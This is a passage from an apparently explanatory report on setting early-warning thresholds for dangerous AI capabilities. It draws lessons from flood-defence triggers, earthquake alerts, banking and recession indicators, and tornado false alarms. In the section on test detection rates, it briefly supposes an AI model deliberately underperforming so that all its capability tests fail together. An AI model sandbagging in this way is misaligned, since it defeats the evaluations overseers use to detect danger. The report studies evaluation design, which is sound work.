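The first alarm comes about eight months before the second on the expected trend. If the research it triggers halves the uncertainty about the harm threshold, the developer can move the second alarm from 1.6 hours to 3.8, provided the best estimate stays at 32 hours. If the research shows that the danger is closer than expected, the developer still has time to act. With a single alarm at 1.6 hours, the developer would start an expensive response based only on its first guess, and a single alarm at 12 hours would usually come too late for it to build anything.

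Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes two main alarm levels for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work. At the lower level, staff would have to report certain abilities to the project's leaders. This level would be set a "significant buffer" below the higher one, where abilities would be unacceptable and trigger a pause. Because abilities may arrive suddenly, she would also require reports every quarter and whenever the computing effort behind a model had grown by a set amount, whatever the tests found.

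A ladder of alarms also has drawbacks. Its lowest alarm is nearly certain to be early, and staff who come to see it as a formality may treat the next one the same way. A company under commercial pressure can answer every alarm with the mildest response and claim to be following its policy. Outsiders can also check one public threshold more easily than several internal ones. If ability jumps enough from one model to the next, it can pass two thresholds at once, and the developer must then start the research and the safeguards at the same time.

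More steps don't protect against a bad indicator either. All three alarms in the example use the time horizon, so if it is measured two doublings too low, all three go off eight months late. A second indicator with different weaknesses, such as reports of actual misuse, would help more than a fourth threshold on the time horizon.

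## Simulations of trigger systems for flood defence and AI evaluations

The margin formula gives an alarm threshold for a single indicator whose errors follow a simple distribution. In more complicated cases, a planner can simulate the danger many times and count how often the alarm would have been right. Flood planners have tried this for sea level, and two recent studies apply the same idea to tests of AI models.

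Flood planners call the indicator a *signpost*, the alarm threshold a *trigger*, and the harm threshold an *adaptation tipping point*, where the existing defence stops meeting its objective. They use these in an *adaptive plan*, which combines modest steps now with larger ones taken only if a signpost reaches its trigger.

### Raising a Dutch sea dam

The Afsluitdijk is a 32-kilometre dam between the Wadden Sea and Lake IJssel. Dutch safety standards allow it to fail once in 10,000 years, and it needs renovation to meet them. Raso and colleagues simulated a decision the government would take around 2050, after the renovation. If the expected failure rate has risen to once in 5,000 years, engineers raise the dam. If it has fallen to once in 12,000 years, they can remove part of the outer core and make room for nature.

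A faster rise in sea level or stronger storm surges (water that wind and low air pressure push against the coast) could increase flood risk. The simulation changes one of these at a time and calculates how an indicator's readings would be spread under today's conditions and at the tipping point. The results are two sets of curves, which the paper calls mappings.

The *trigger-probability mapping* plots the chances of a false alarm and of a miss for every possible trigger. The *trigger-consequences mapping* multiplies each chance by its cost, which is 380 million euros for raising the dam needlessly and 320 million for the additional flood risk if nobody raises it in time. (The needless action is a Type I error in statistics, though one sentence in the paper swaps the labels.)

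The ten-year average rate of sea-level rise detects a faster rise almost without error. But it misses stronger storms at nearly any trigger level that avoids false alarms, because storms don't change the average sea level. A planner who simulated only sea-level rise would therefore overestimate how well this indicator warns of flood risk.

Faster sea-level rise and stronger storms both raise the highest water level of the year. The 20-year average of this second indicator detects either change. The total cost is lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which change occurs.

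No trigger on the same indicator reliably detects a *fall* in risk. A rough calculation from the study's parameters shows why. The highest surge of the year has a standard deviation of about 50 centimetres, so a 20-year average has a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres. The failure rate doubles when storm surges rise by about 27 centimetres, which is large compared with this variation. But it falls from one in 10,000 to one in 12,000 when they drop by only 7 centimetres. With the trigger halfway between the old and new averages, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the change are each about 11 percent for the rise and 38 percent for the drop.

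Raso and colleagues then added four neighbouring stations and found usable triggers, though still with a "non-negligible" risk of error. Five independent records would reduce the noise from 11 centimetres to 5 and the chance of each error to about 24 percent. But the simulation ignores correlation between the stations, and a single storm can raise the water at all five. If the correlation between their yearly maximums were 0.8, the noise would fall to only about 10 centimetres.

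The simulation also treats all 20 readings as if the sea had already been at its 2050 level when each was taken. A real 20-year average would reflect the sea level about ten years earlier. If the sea were rising by 10 millimetres a year, the average would be about 10 centimetres too low, an error nearly as large as the noise. The indicator would therefore miss a fast rise more often than the curves show.

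Its cost curves also have a hidden assumption that the tipping point is as likely to have arrived as not. They add the cost of a false alarm, which applies if nothing has changed, to the cost of a miss, which applies if the tipping point has arrived, and give both equal weight. If a planner thought there was only a 10 percent chance of the stronger storms, the lowest-cost trigger for detecting them would be about 10 centimetres higher.

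Raising the dam costs 380 million euros, while the additional risk at the tipping point costs 320 million. Unless the higher dam also reduces today's risk, it costs more than it saves even when the alarm is correct. The reason to build it would then be the legal safety standard or harms missing from the estimate, which covers only economic costs for which there were data.

### Choosing what to monitor

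The Afsluitdijk results depend more on the indicator than on the trigger. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Delta Programme, which prepares all of the Netherlands for floods and droughts, chose dozens of indicators. A good indicator is measurable, gives warning early enough and rarely gives a wrong warning. The people who must act on it also have to find it convincing, and it has to fit how their institutions make decisions.

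It is hard to get all of this from one indicator. Measurements close to the cause, such as global average sea level, usually contain less noise and can show a change sooner. Flood damage depends on many other things, including how much people have built near the water. But officials are responsible for preventing damage, so they may find it a more convincing indicator.

The programme's list includes several ways to get an earlier warning. Average summer river flow should show a change sooner than extreme flows do, and data from ten rivers in north-western Europe should show it sooner than data from one. For storm-surge barriers, the list includes the number of closure alarms as well as the number of closures, because alarms are more frequent.

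Haasnoot and colleagues subtract the lead time from the date of the tipping point to get the *decision node*, the last date on which the planner can start the next action and still finish in time. The lead time depends on earlier works, since engineers can build on some but have to remove others first. Ideally, a weak signal prompts research well before the decision node, and a strong one follows in time for the decision.

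In the programme's first round, a possible acceleration in sea-level rise was a weak signal of this kind. It led to more research but did not speed up any construction. Some participants doubted that the programme needed a separate alarm system, because it already reviews its plans every six years. That objection is reasonable for sea-level rise, but an AI time horizon on the current trend would double 18 times between reviews.

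Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues compared two indicators on real records in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019). They imagined that the city of Niamey in Niger had adopted an adaptive plan in 1985, and replayed the river's flow up to 2013. The city's levees contain flows of up to 2,000 cubic metres a second, and the plan calls for higher levees if floods become more frequent than once in 25 years.

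One indicator, the average of the yearly maximum flows over 15 years, started to climb in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible triggers in 2012. The other, the single highest flow in 25 years, stayed below all its possible triggers until 2010 and clearly passed them in 2012. The paper calls the average an early warning and the maximum a confirmation.

Both indicators gave a clear answer in the same year, so the early warning came from the average's long climb rather than from an earlier alarm. A planner would have gained time only by acting during that climb, while the average was still within the range of its possible triggers. Another drawback of the maximum is that it can pass a trigger near the levees' capacity only when the river reaches that height, and by then the city may already be flooding.

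### Counting storm tides in New Zealand

Extreme floods are too rare to provide much warning, but rising seas also make smaller floods more frequent. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, used this to build three levels from one measurement, the height of storm tides (the sea level produced by tide and surge together). They combined records from six New Zealand tide gauges with three scenarios of sea-level rise. For each level, they calculated when a ten-year window would begin in which five storm tides of a given height were expected.

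| Level | Chance of such a storm tide in a year at today's sea level | Expected number in the ten-year window | Median start of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal: start planning | 18% | 5 | 2030 |
| Trigger: start the response | 5% | 5 | 2043 |
| Harm threshold | 1% | 5 | 2054 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the dates of the signal and the trigger, but the correct order is clear from the rest.) At the harm threshold, a flood that now happens about once a century would happen every other year.

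Stephens and colleagues are 80 percent confident that the signal will come before the harm threshold, but only 50 percent confident that the trigger will. Using a more common storm tide as the trigger would raise the 50 percent figure, but the trigger might then come decades before anyone needs the response. The range of possible dates is so wide that they found it hard to choose a trigger level that would reliably come before the threshold without coming far too early.

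Most of these premature alarms would be early rather than groundless. If the sea stopped rising and each year had an independent 18 percent chance of such a storm tide, only about 2 percent of ten-year windows would contain five or more such years. The chance of setting off the trigger would be far smaller.

The overlap between the forecast dates is a problem for anyone who has to fix a date now, but it matters less to a council that waits for the storm tides themselves. The dates overlap because the trigger in a slowly rising sea may come later than the harm threshold in a fast-rising one. In any one future, the trigger can't come after the harm threshold, because any storm tide high enough to count towards the threshold also counts towards the trigger. A council that waits still needs the time between the two to be longer than its lead time.

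The median dates leave a council 11 years, but counting the storm tides uses up most of them. The dates in the table mark the *start* of each ten-year window, and the fifth storm tide will usually come near the end. A council that begins counting in 2043 may not reach five until the early 2050s, just as the window for the harm threshold opens, which leaves little time for a response as slow as moving a community. Five is also only the expected number. If each year has an even chance of such a storm tide, ten years will contain fewer than five of them 38 percent of the time.

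The same three levels worked poorly at most of the foreign sites. At Cabo San Lucas in Mexico and in Zanzibar, tides dominate, so a once-a-century storm tide is barely higher than a common one. A small rise in sea level takes the water past all three levels in quick succession, and the early signals are already occurring. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, large surges make rare storm tides much higher than common ones, and these sites would probably not reach the New Zealand harm threshold before 2200.

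Stephens and colleagues therefore chose new levels for each place. For Zanzibar, they set the harm threshold at fifty once-a-century storm tides in ten years, ten times the New Zealand number, which clearly separated the three dates. But this chooses the harm threshold to suit the alarm. People in Zanzibar would presumably find five such floods in a decade unacceptable too, and if so, no alarm based on storm tides will give them much notice. The paper does say that communities should choose their own harm thresholds in practice, and it recommends adding social signals, such as insurers withdrawing from an area.

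The simulation assumes that the sea will rise but storms will not change. More frequent storm tides would bring all three dates forward. Greater uncertainty about storm tides, with the same median, would mainly widen the range of dates.

### Tests that detect only some dangerous abilities

A tide gauge measures the water directly, but an AI developer sees only the abilities its tests bring out. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem by placing all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity. Each test checks for a particular level of severity, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. A test for a level above the AI's true ability is always negative.

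Let *y*\* be the harm threshold and *yₜ* the true level of the newest model. The chance that testing has detected the crossing is

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where *r(u)* is the *test sensitivity*, the rate at which tests detect danger around level *u*. Over a very short stretch of the scale, *du*, the tests miss the danger with probability 1 − *r(u) du*. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole stretch from the threshold to the model's true level gives the exponential. If *r* is constant and the danger rises by one unit per step, the average lag is about 1/*r* steps.

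In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the harm threshold is 5, and each step adds one unit of danger. Strong testing detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps and weak testing after 1.5. Sensitivities of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing reproduce these averages. Bova and colleagues then lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6 to represent evaluators running out of resources for harder tests.

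| Testing | Average lag when the crossing is detected | Chance that it is never detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 steps | Close to zero |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong, but thin above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak, and thin above level 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

For the last figure, a sensitivity of 0.5 over one unit and 0.1 over four units adds up to 0.9, so the formula gives a chance of a miss of *e*^(−0.9), or 41 percent. The strong programme does much better because it has a good chance of detecting the danger between levels 5 and 6, before its tests thin out.

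The weak programme's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when its testing gets worse, because it now misses many of the crossings it would have detected late, and these drop out of the average. A developer that reported only its average lag would appear to have improved.

A step in this model has no fixed length in months. If one step were one doubling of the time horizon, which takes four months on the running trend, the lags of 0.5 and 1.5 steps would be two and six months, and the six-month lag would use up the whole lead time.

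Bova and colleagues also tried concentrating the tests above level 6. This added about one step to the lag compared with strong testing throughout, and the developer saw little of the danger as it approached. In another simulation, competition between companies quickly reduced investment in new tests. The early tests tracked the danger well for a while, and the gap between estimated and actual danger shrank. Then the models advanced beyond what the tests could measure, the gap widened just past the harm threshold, and the developer was very unlikely to detect the crossing. A good record with easier tests is therefore weak evidence that harder ones will work. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests slightly ahead of current models and much more severe ones.

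These results assume that tests never give a false positive, an assumption that Bova and colleagues say it would be useful to relax. It makes more tests and a lower threshold always better in the simulation, which therefore can't show where to set the alarm. Suppose instead that tests falsely detect abilities at a rate of 0.05 per unit of the scale. A harmless AI model at level 4 would then have a 22 percent chance of at least one false positive between levels 5 and 10. One is enough to set off the alarm, because the estimate is the highest level detected.

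The formula also assumes that the tests fail independently. An AI model that deliberately underperforms could make them all fail together. If there were a 20 percent chance of that, the chance of missing the crossing would be at least 20 percent no matter how many tests the developer ran.

### When the testing budget runs short

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) replaced the abstract scale with METR's data. The simulation tests a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the time horizon doubling every seven months. The harm threshold is a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. Bova calls this roughly two weeks, which is right for continuous work (12 days), but a person working 40 hours a week would need more than seven weeks.

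A full evaluation includes tasks that the model completes between 10 and 90 percent of the time. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long also costs about twice as much to run. When money is short, the simulated evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. These are also the longest and most expensive, so halving the budget removes only about one doubling of task length from the top of the range.

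Bova compared two ways of turning the results into an alarm. The *logistic estimate* fits METR's curve of success against task length and reads the time horizon from it. The *weighted score* sums the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight. This resembles the usual practice of setting a threshold as a share of tasks solved.

The logistic estimate detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late or, increasingly often, not at all during the simulated period.

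A small example shows how a budget cut can disable the weighted score. Take four levels of difficulty with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model right at the harm threshold succeeds on 100, 90, 70 and 40 percent of the tasks at these levels, so its score is

$$1 \times 1.0 + 2 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.7 + 4 \times 0.4 = 6.5$$

and the developer sets the alarm at 6.5. If it can't afford the hardest level, even a perfect model scores only 6, and the alarm can never go off. A fitted curve still works, because the drop from 90 to 70 percent suggests a success rate of about 40 percent at the missing level. A developer that keeps the weighted score has to recalculate its alarm threshold whenever it drops a level.

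But the logistic estimate had an advantage because Bova also generated the success rates from a logistic curve. The curve had the same slope for every model, although Bova found that real slopes vary quite a lot. If the hardest tasks were easier for AI than the curve predicts, and the true success rate at the missing level was 70 percent, the fitted curve would put the time horizon too low and the alarm would come late.

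"Not at all" may also partly mean "not by 2030". Going from a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025 to 291 hours takes eight doublings, or nearly five years at the simulated pace. The crossing therefore falls close to the end of the simulation, leaving little time for a late detection. In METR's newer estimates, the trend is about twice as fast, which would bring the crossing forward by years.

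### What the assumptions decide in advance

A simulation is more convincing when an alarm fails in it than when one succeeds, because the modeller may have built in the conditions that the alarm needs. An alarm based on the rate of sea-level rise could not detect stronger storms even in a simplified sea with known noise, and it would do no better in a more complicated one. One way to check a successful alarm is to generate the data under one set of assumptions and run the alarm under another. For the logistic estimate, the data could come from a curve that bends at the high-difficulty end, or from one whose slope changes from model to model.

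Flood simulations also start from better knowledge of how the indicator relates to the harm. Engineers have formulas for how much water goes over a dam at a given sea level and wave height, and tide gauges provide decades of readings. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a test score relates to the damage an AI model could do. Bova and colleagues considered estimating test sensitivity from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They concluded that the published results are not enough and that researchers also need experiments to measure how accurate each test is. A developer could, for example, train a model to have a harmless but well-hidden skill and count how often its evaluators find it.

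Most of these simulations assume that somebody acts when the alarm goes off. Stephens and colleagues note that in practice, decision makers tend to wait for an extreme event, because it does immediate damage and the people affected demand a response. A council that waits in this way will not act until the first disaster, even if its plan sets an earlier trigger.

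## Warnings in weather and economics: accuracy and public response

Flood planners and AI evaluators simulate alarms because they have few real ones to study. Banking crises, recessions and tornadoes have happened often enough for researchers to check alarm rules against actual events. Earthquake scientists have enough records of shaking to calculate how often an alert would be right. Tornado researchers have also studied whether people still take shelter after repeated false alarms.

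### Earthquake alerts

Earthquake early warning systems use sensors near the fault to detect an earthquake that has already begun, so that they can warn places the shaking has not yet reached. A computer estimates the shaking at each place from the earthquake's size and distance, and sends an alert if the estimate passes a chosen level. Scientists often measure shaking by its peak acceleration, as a percentage of gravity (%g). Light shaking is about 2%g and very strong shaking about 20%g.

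*The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much warning an ideal system could give. Only a large earthquake causes strong shaking far from where it began, but it starts out looking like a small one and takes time to grow. In the paper's main scenario, a rupture begins off the coast of northern California and runs down the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco until it reaches magnitude 8. After 20 seconds it has reached magnitude 7, but the system still forecasts shaking of only 2%g (2% of the acceleration due to gravity) in San Francisco. It cannot forecast 20%g there until about 67 seconds after the rupture begins.

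| Alert level | Warning time in San Francisco |
|---|---|
| 20%g | 8 seconds |
| 10%g | 19 seconds |
| 5%g | 33 seconds |
| 2%g | 48 seconds |

Each warning time ends when shaking of that strength arrives. If the system needs 2 seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert, and a person needs 3 seconds to get under a desk, an 8-second warning leaves 3 seconds to spare. An alert at 2%g gives people far more time, but it would usually be unnecessary, because most ruptures stop before they reach magnitude 8.

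A second study, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019), estimated how often alerts would be right if a system could determine the final size and position of every earthquake the moment it began. The only remaining error would be the natural variation in shaking, which has a standard deviation of a factor of two. The study simulated 10 million earthquakes and a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20%g.

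| Alert when expected shaking reaches | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that turn out to be false |
|---|---|---|
| 48.6%g | 98% | 6% |
| 20%g | 72% | 31% |
| 8.2%g | 27% | 70% |

An earthquake warning system that sends alerts only when it expects shaking to reach the damage level, 20%g, misses nearly three-quarters of damaging earthquakes. At a given distance, one more unit of magnitude doubles the shaking but makes an earthquake ten times rarer, so many more earthquakes are expected to fall just short of 20%g than to exceed it. About one in six of those expected to produce 10%g will produce 20%g or more, and the system sends no alert for them.

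The lower level of 8.2%g is 1.3 standard deviations below the damage level, which allows for noise in the same way as the margin formula. A user whose damage would cost 100 times as much as the precaution does best with an even lower alert level. An alert at 6.4%g would reduce this user's losses by 80 percent, compared with 28 percent for an alert at 20%g.

Even if 70 percent of alerts are false, false alerts can be rare, because the percentage doesn't measure how often the alarm goes off. In the simulation, a typical Californian site shakes at more than 20%g about once in 200 years. With the alert threshold at 8.2%g, a user there would get roughly one false alert a century. A user who wants warning of much weaker shaking would get far more false alerts. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* gives a figure of four false warnings a decade for a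 system with an excellent chance of catching earthquakes that occur twice a decade.

Real earthquake warning systems do worse than an ideal one. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through a working algorithm. The algorithm could send an alert within 4 seconds of the start of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, and low alert levels gave up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning in some strongly shaken areas. But it made two errors that studies assuming perfect knowledge of the source leave out. It tends to underestimate the largest earthquakes because it uses only the first four seconds of the initial waves, and it initially mislocated one of the earthquakes.

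### Banking crises and the end of the trend

Bank supervisors need an alarm that goes off years ahead of a crisis, because banks take time to raise capital. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, recommended an indicator called the credit-to-GDP gap in its *Guidance for National Authorities Operating the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*. The gap is the debt of a country's households and firms as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. A large gap means debt has grown unusually fast.

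Below a gap of 2 percentage points, the guide asks for no extra capital. Between 2 and 10 points, it asks banks to hold extra capital equal to

$$2.5\% \times \frac{\text{gap} - 2}{8}$$

of their assets, weighted by risk. Above 10 points, the extra capital stays at 2.5 percent.

The committee chose both values by looking at past crises. The gap had to stay below the lower value in normal times but pass it at least two or three years before a crisis, because banks get a year to raise the capital. It had to pass the upper value before major crises. *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) scores each indicator and threshold by how many crises had a signal beforehand and how often a signal came with no crisis after it. Among the thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises, it prefers the one with the fewest false signals relative to correct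 ones. An acceptable threshold could therefore still miss up to a third of crises. The credit gap did best as a guide for building up capital.

*The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compares the gaps that American officials would have calculated at the time with the gaps that later data gave for the same dates. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Corrections to the credit and GDP figures caused only a small part of them, and most came from later data changing the estimate of the trend from which the gap is measured. If a gap of 6 points can be wrong by 6 points, the correct amount of extra capital for banks could be anything from zero to the full 2.5 percent. The paper also estimates that acting on such errors could reduce lending substantially, although interest rates on loans would rise only modestly.

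The latest part of a trend is the hardest to estimate because there are readings on only one side of it. A small calculation with the running example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer fits a trend to 11 time horizons measured seven weeks apart, with independent errors of half a doubling. These are the standard errors of the fitted trend, in doublings:

| Point on the trend | Straight line | Curve that can bend once |
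|---|---|---|
| Middle reading | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Latest reading | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Six months ahead | 0.44 | 1.21 |

A developer needs to know the trend at the latest reading and beyond, but the estimate is nearly twice as uncertain at the latest reading as in the middle of the series. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line makes the forecast much worse, with an error of 1.21 doublings, or almost five months of progress. A straight line avoids this error only if progress has been steady, which a developer can't confirm with 11 readings.

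The gap's defenders reply that the revisions don't matter. In *The Credit-to-GDP Gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) point out that supervisors have only the gap as calculated at the time. The tests on past crises also used that version, calculating the trend from data up to each date, so the gap gave useful warnings despite the errors at the end of the trend. In *Why You Should Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, named after the standard method for calculating the trend, Drehmann and Yetman (2018) tried other ways of calculating the gap and found that none gave clearly better warnings.

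This reply is a good defence of a banking alarm. The alarm is meant to go off before crises, so a poor estimate of the trend matters only if it makes the alarm go off at the wrong time. But the reply works only because the alarm can be tested against a list of past crises.

### Recessions and the Sahm rule

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) officially dates American recessions. Since 1978 it has taken an average of 6.3 months to announce that a recession has begun. A recession alarm can therefore be useful even if it goes off a month or two after the recession starts.

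The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best-known recession alarm in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the past 12 months. By August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the rule had detected every recession since 1970 and given two false alarms.

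Fortune reported that in late July 2024, when the indicator stood at 0.43, Sahm warned that it was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market. On 2 August the government announced that unemployment had risen to 4.3 percent, which took the indicator past 0.5. Sahm said the same day that she was not worried about the country being in a recession at that moment (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). According to Fortune, she explained that unemployment rises both when employers cut jobs and when more people look for work. Immigration had brought many new job seekers, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

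She was right, and the NBER has not dated a recession to that period. But experts have also explained away correct alarms. In August 2008 the economist Edward Leamer circulated a paper arguing that there was no chance the United States was in a recession. The NBER later determined that one had begun in January 2008. If experts can overrule an alarm when it sounds, the rule is only as reliable as their judgement, so it would help to write down beforehand what evidence can cancel the alarm.

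### The frontier between early and precise detection

Michaillat (2025), in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, searched for a better rule. Job vacancies fall in a recession as unemployment rises, so he combined the two indicators in 69,212 ways and tried 10,000 thresholds on each combination. Of these 692 million rules, 2.3 million were "perfect", meaning they gave exactly 15 alarms for the 15 recessions between 1929 and 2021.

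To choose among them, he measured each rule's average delay and how much the delay varied from one recession to the next. The frontier consists of the 210 rules that no other rule beats on one measure without losing on the other. It runs from a rule that gives its alarm 3.5 months late on average (standard deviation 1.6 months) to one that gives it 273 months early (standard deviation 130 months). An alarm nearly 23 years early is useless, but it could count as perfect because the test paired the first alarm with the first recession, and so on in order, however far apart they were.

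Michaillat kept the seven rules on the frontier with a standard deviation below three months. On average, they signaled a recession 2.2 months after it began. They gave a 71 percent probability that the United States was already in a recession in May 2025, but the NBER has not dated a recession to that month. Versions trained on shorter periods gave probabilities from 25 to 83 percent for the same month.

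Other data show the same trade-off. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found 1.8 million perfect rules. The most precise of them had almost no delay on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 months, and the rules that signaled earlier were much less consistent. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) found 137,457 perfect rules for the United States. With so many rules to try, a perfect record is easy to find, so it is weak evidence that a rule will detect the next recession.

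In a 2026 revision, Michaillat tested rules on recessions they had not been fitted to. He compared 34 ways of choosing a rule and, at each date, used whichever had done best up to then. The chosen rules detected all six recessions since 1978. On average, they gave a first warning 1.2 months after a recession started and reached certainty after 4.8 months. But they also falsely signaled a recession during the 2023–2024 slowdown, reaching 100 percent certainty in July 2024.

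The seven methods that chose rules purely for being early ranked last of the 34. In the worst of them, the monthly recession probabilities added up to nearly 23 out of a possible 24 over the two years of the slowdown. This result depends heavily on that episode, the only one of the seven test periods in which false alarms were penalised. In the other six, the early rules ranked in the middle. This suggests that early rules do little harm until something unusual happens that looks like a recession.

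A recession rule that requires both unemployment and vacancies to worsen has less noise than a rule based on one indicator, so its threshold can be lower. One such rule detected recessions with an average delay of 1.2 months, compared with 2.7 for the Sahm rule. But using two indicators did not prevent a false alarm in 2023 and 2024, because both come from the labour market and both moved as they would in a recession.

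The slowdown also shows that a long record is weak evidence that a rule will stay accurate, since a third of the rules that had been perfect until then failed. For the rule that Michaillat now uses, only thresholds between 0.47 and 0.53 points separate all 15 recessions from the slowdown. An unusually mild recession or a slightly worse slowdown would leave no such threshold.

A rule that avoids false alarms also tends not to trigger at the start of a recession. Employ America, an advocacy group, argued in 2024 that such rules are useful for responding to a recession but not for preventing one, because some risk remains even when they have not triggered. An AI developer needs an alarm that triggers early enough for prevention.

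### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

A false alarm prompts an unnecessary response. It may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if the effect is large, it should be visible in how people respond to them.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms, allowing for other differences between the storms and places. When the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. This effect was about as large as that of warning time. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties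 by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed the public for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. People disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, and their impressions of how often warnings were false did not match their county's record. Yet people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

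Lim and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who *believed* that more warnings were false were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Respondents also overestimated how accurate warnings are.

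Both surveys make the result on casualties harder to explain, because people can hardly react to a false-alarm rate they don't know. They might react to the last few alarms they remember without being able to give a percentage. Or the areas with many false alarms might differ in a way the comparison missed, such as how hard their storms are to forecast. Casualty figures, unlike survey answers, don't depend on what people remember or want to admit. It seems more likely than not that false alarms do some harm, but none of these three studies can show that they cause it, because nobody assigned false alarms to counties at random.

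In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. A computer gave advice, and the experimenters varied how often it raised a false alarm. People who got more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. But the effect was modest, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

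Lowering the earthquake alert level from 20%g to 8.2%g raises the share of damaging earthquakes with an alert from 28 to 73 percent. The lower level protects fewer people only if a cry-wolf effect reduces the share of people who respond by more than 62 percent. Nothing in the tornado studies suggests an effect that large, although tornado casualties do not directly measure how many people respond. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (*Science*, 2019) cautions that much of what researchers know about responses to earthquake alerts is anecdotal.

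False alarms may have a different effect in an AI company. Thousands of strangers are expected to spend half an hour in the basement after a tornado warning, while a few managers are expected to spend months and a lot of money responding to a capability alarm. A single false alarm wastes much more of the managers' time and money, and they will remember it. But they can read the evidence behind the alarm, which the public can't do with a tornado warning. The road-salting result suggests giving managers the estimated probability of danger with every alarm, so that one at 10 percent doesn't look like a mistake when nothing happens.

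### Groups that face an uncertain danger line

An alarm can also fail because several parties have to respond and each would rather leave it to the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, using groups of ten players who could each pay into a common effort. Players could propose a target and make pledges before paying. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum.

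When players knew the threshold, groups nearly always avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed. The groups still agreed on targets but didn't pay enough to meet them.

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each player loses $15 if the group falls short, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* dollars wide. Once the total is inside that range, one more dollar lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*w*. That is worth

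$$\frac{15}{w} \text{ dollars to the player who pays it, and } \frac{150}{w} \text{ dollars to all ten players}$$

If the range is narrower than $15, each player gains by paying, provided the others have paid their share. If it is between $15 and $150 wide, the group gains from every extra dollar but the person who pays it loses. With a range of $100, for instance, a player who pays a dollar gets only 15 cents back.

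The formula implies a sudden change in behaviour. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by varying the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Behaviour differed sharply on either side of a certain width. Groups with a narrower range often avoided crossing the threshold, while those with a wider range almost always crossed it.

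Research that halves the uncertainty about the harm threshold always reduces a single developer's expected loss, but it might change nothing for a group of competing developers if the range of possible thresholds is still too wide afterwards. Agreeing on an exact alarm threshold wouldn't solve this. The players could also agree on an exact target, but they had little reason to keep to it because falling slightly short added only slightly to the risk. An agreement between developers would need some other penalty for breaking it, such as a fine.

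The experiments used small sums and a short game. Real companies deal with each other for years and can punish a competitor that breaks its word, which may make cooperation easier. But they also gain more by defecting than the participants did.

### Lessons for a danger that has never occurred

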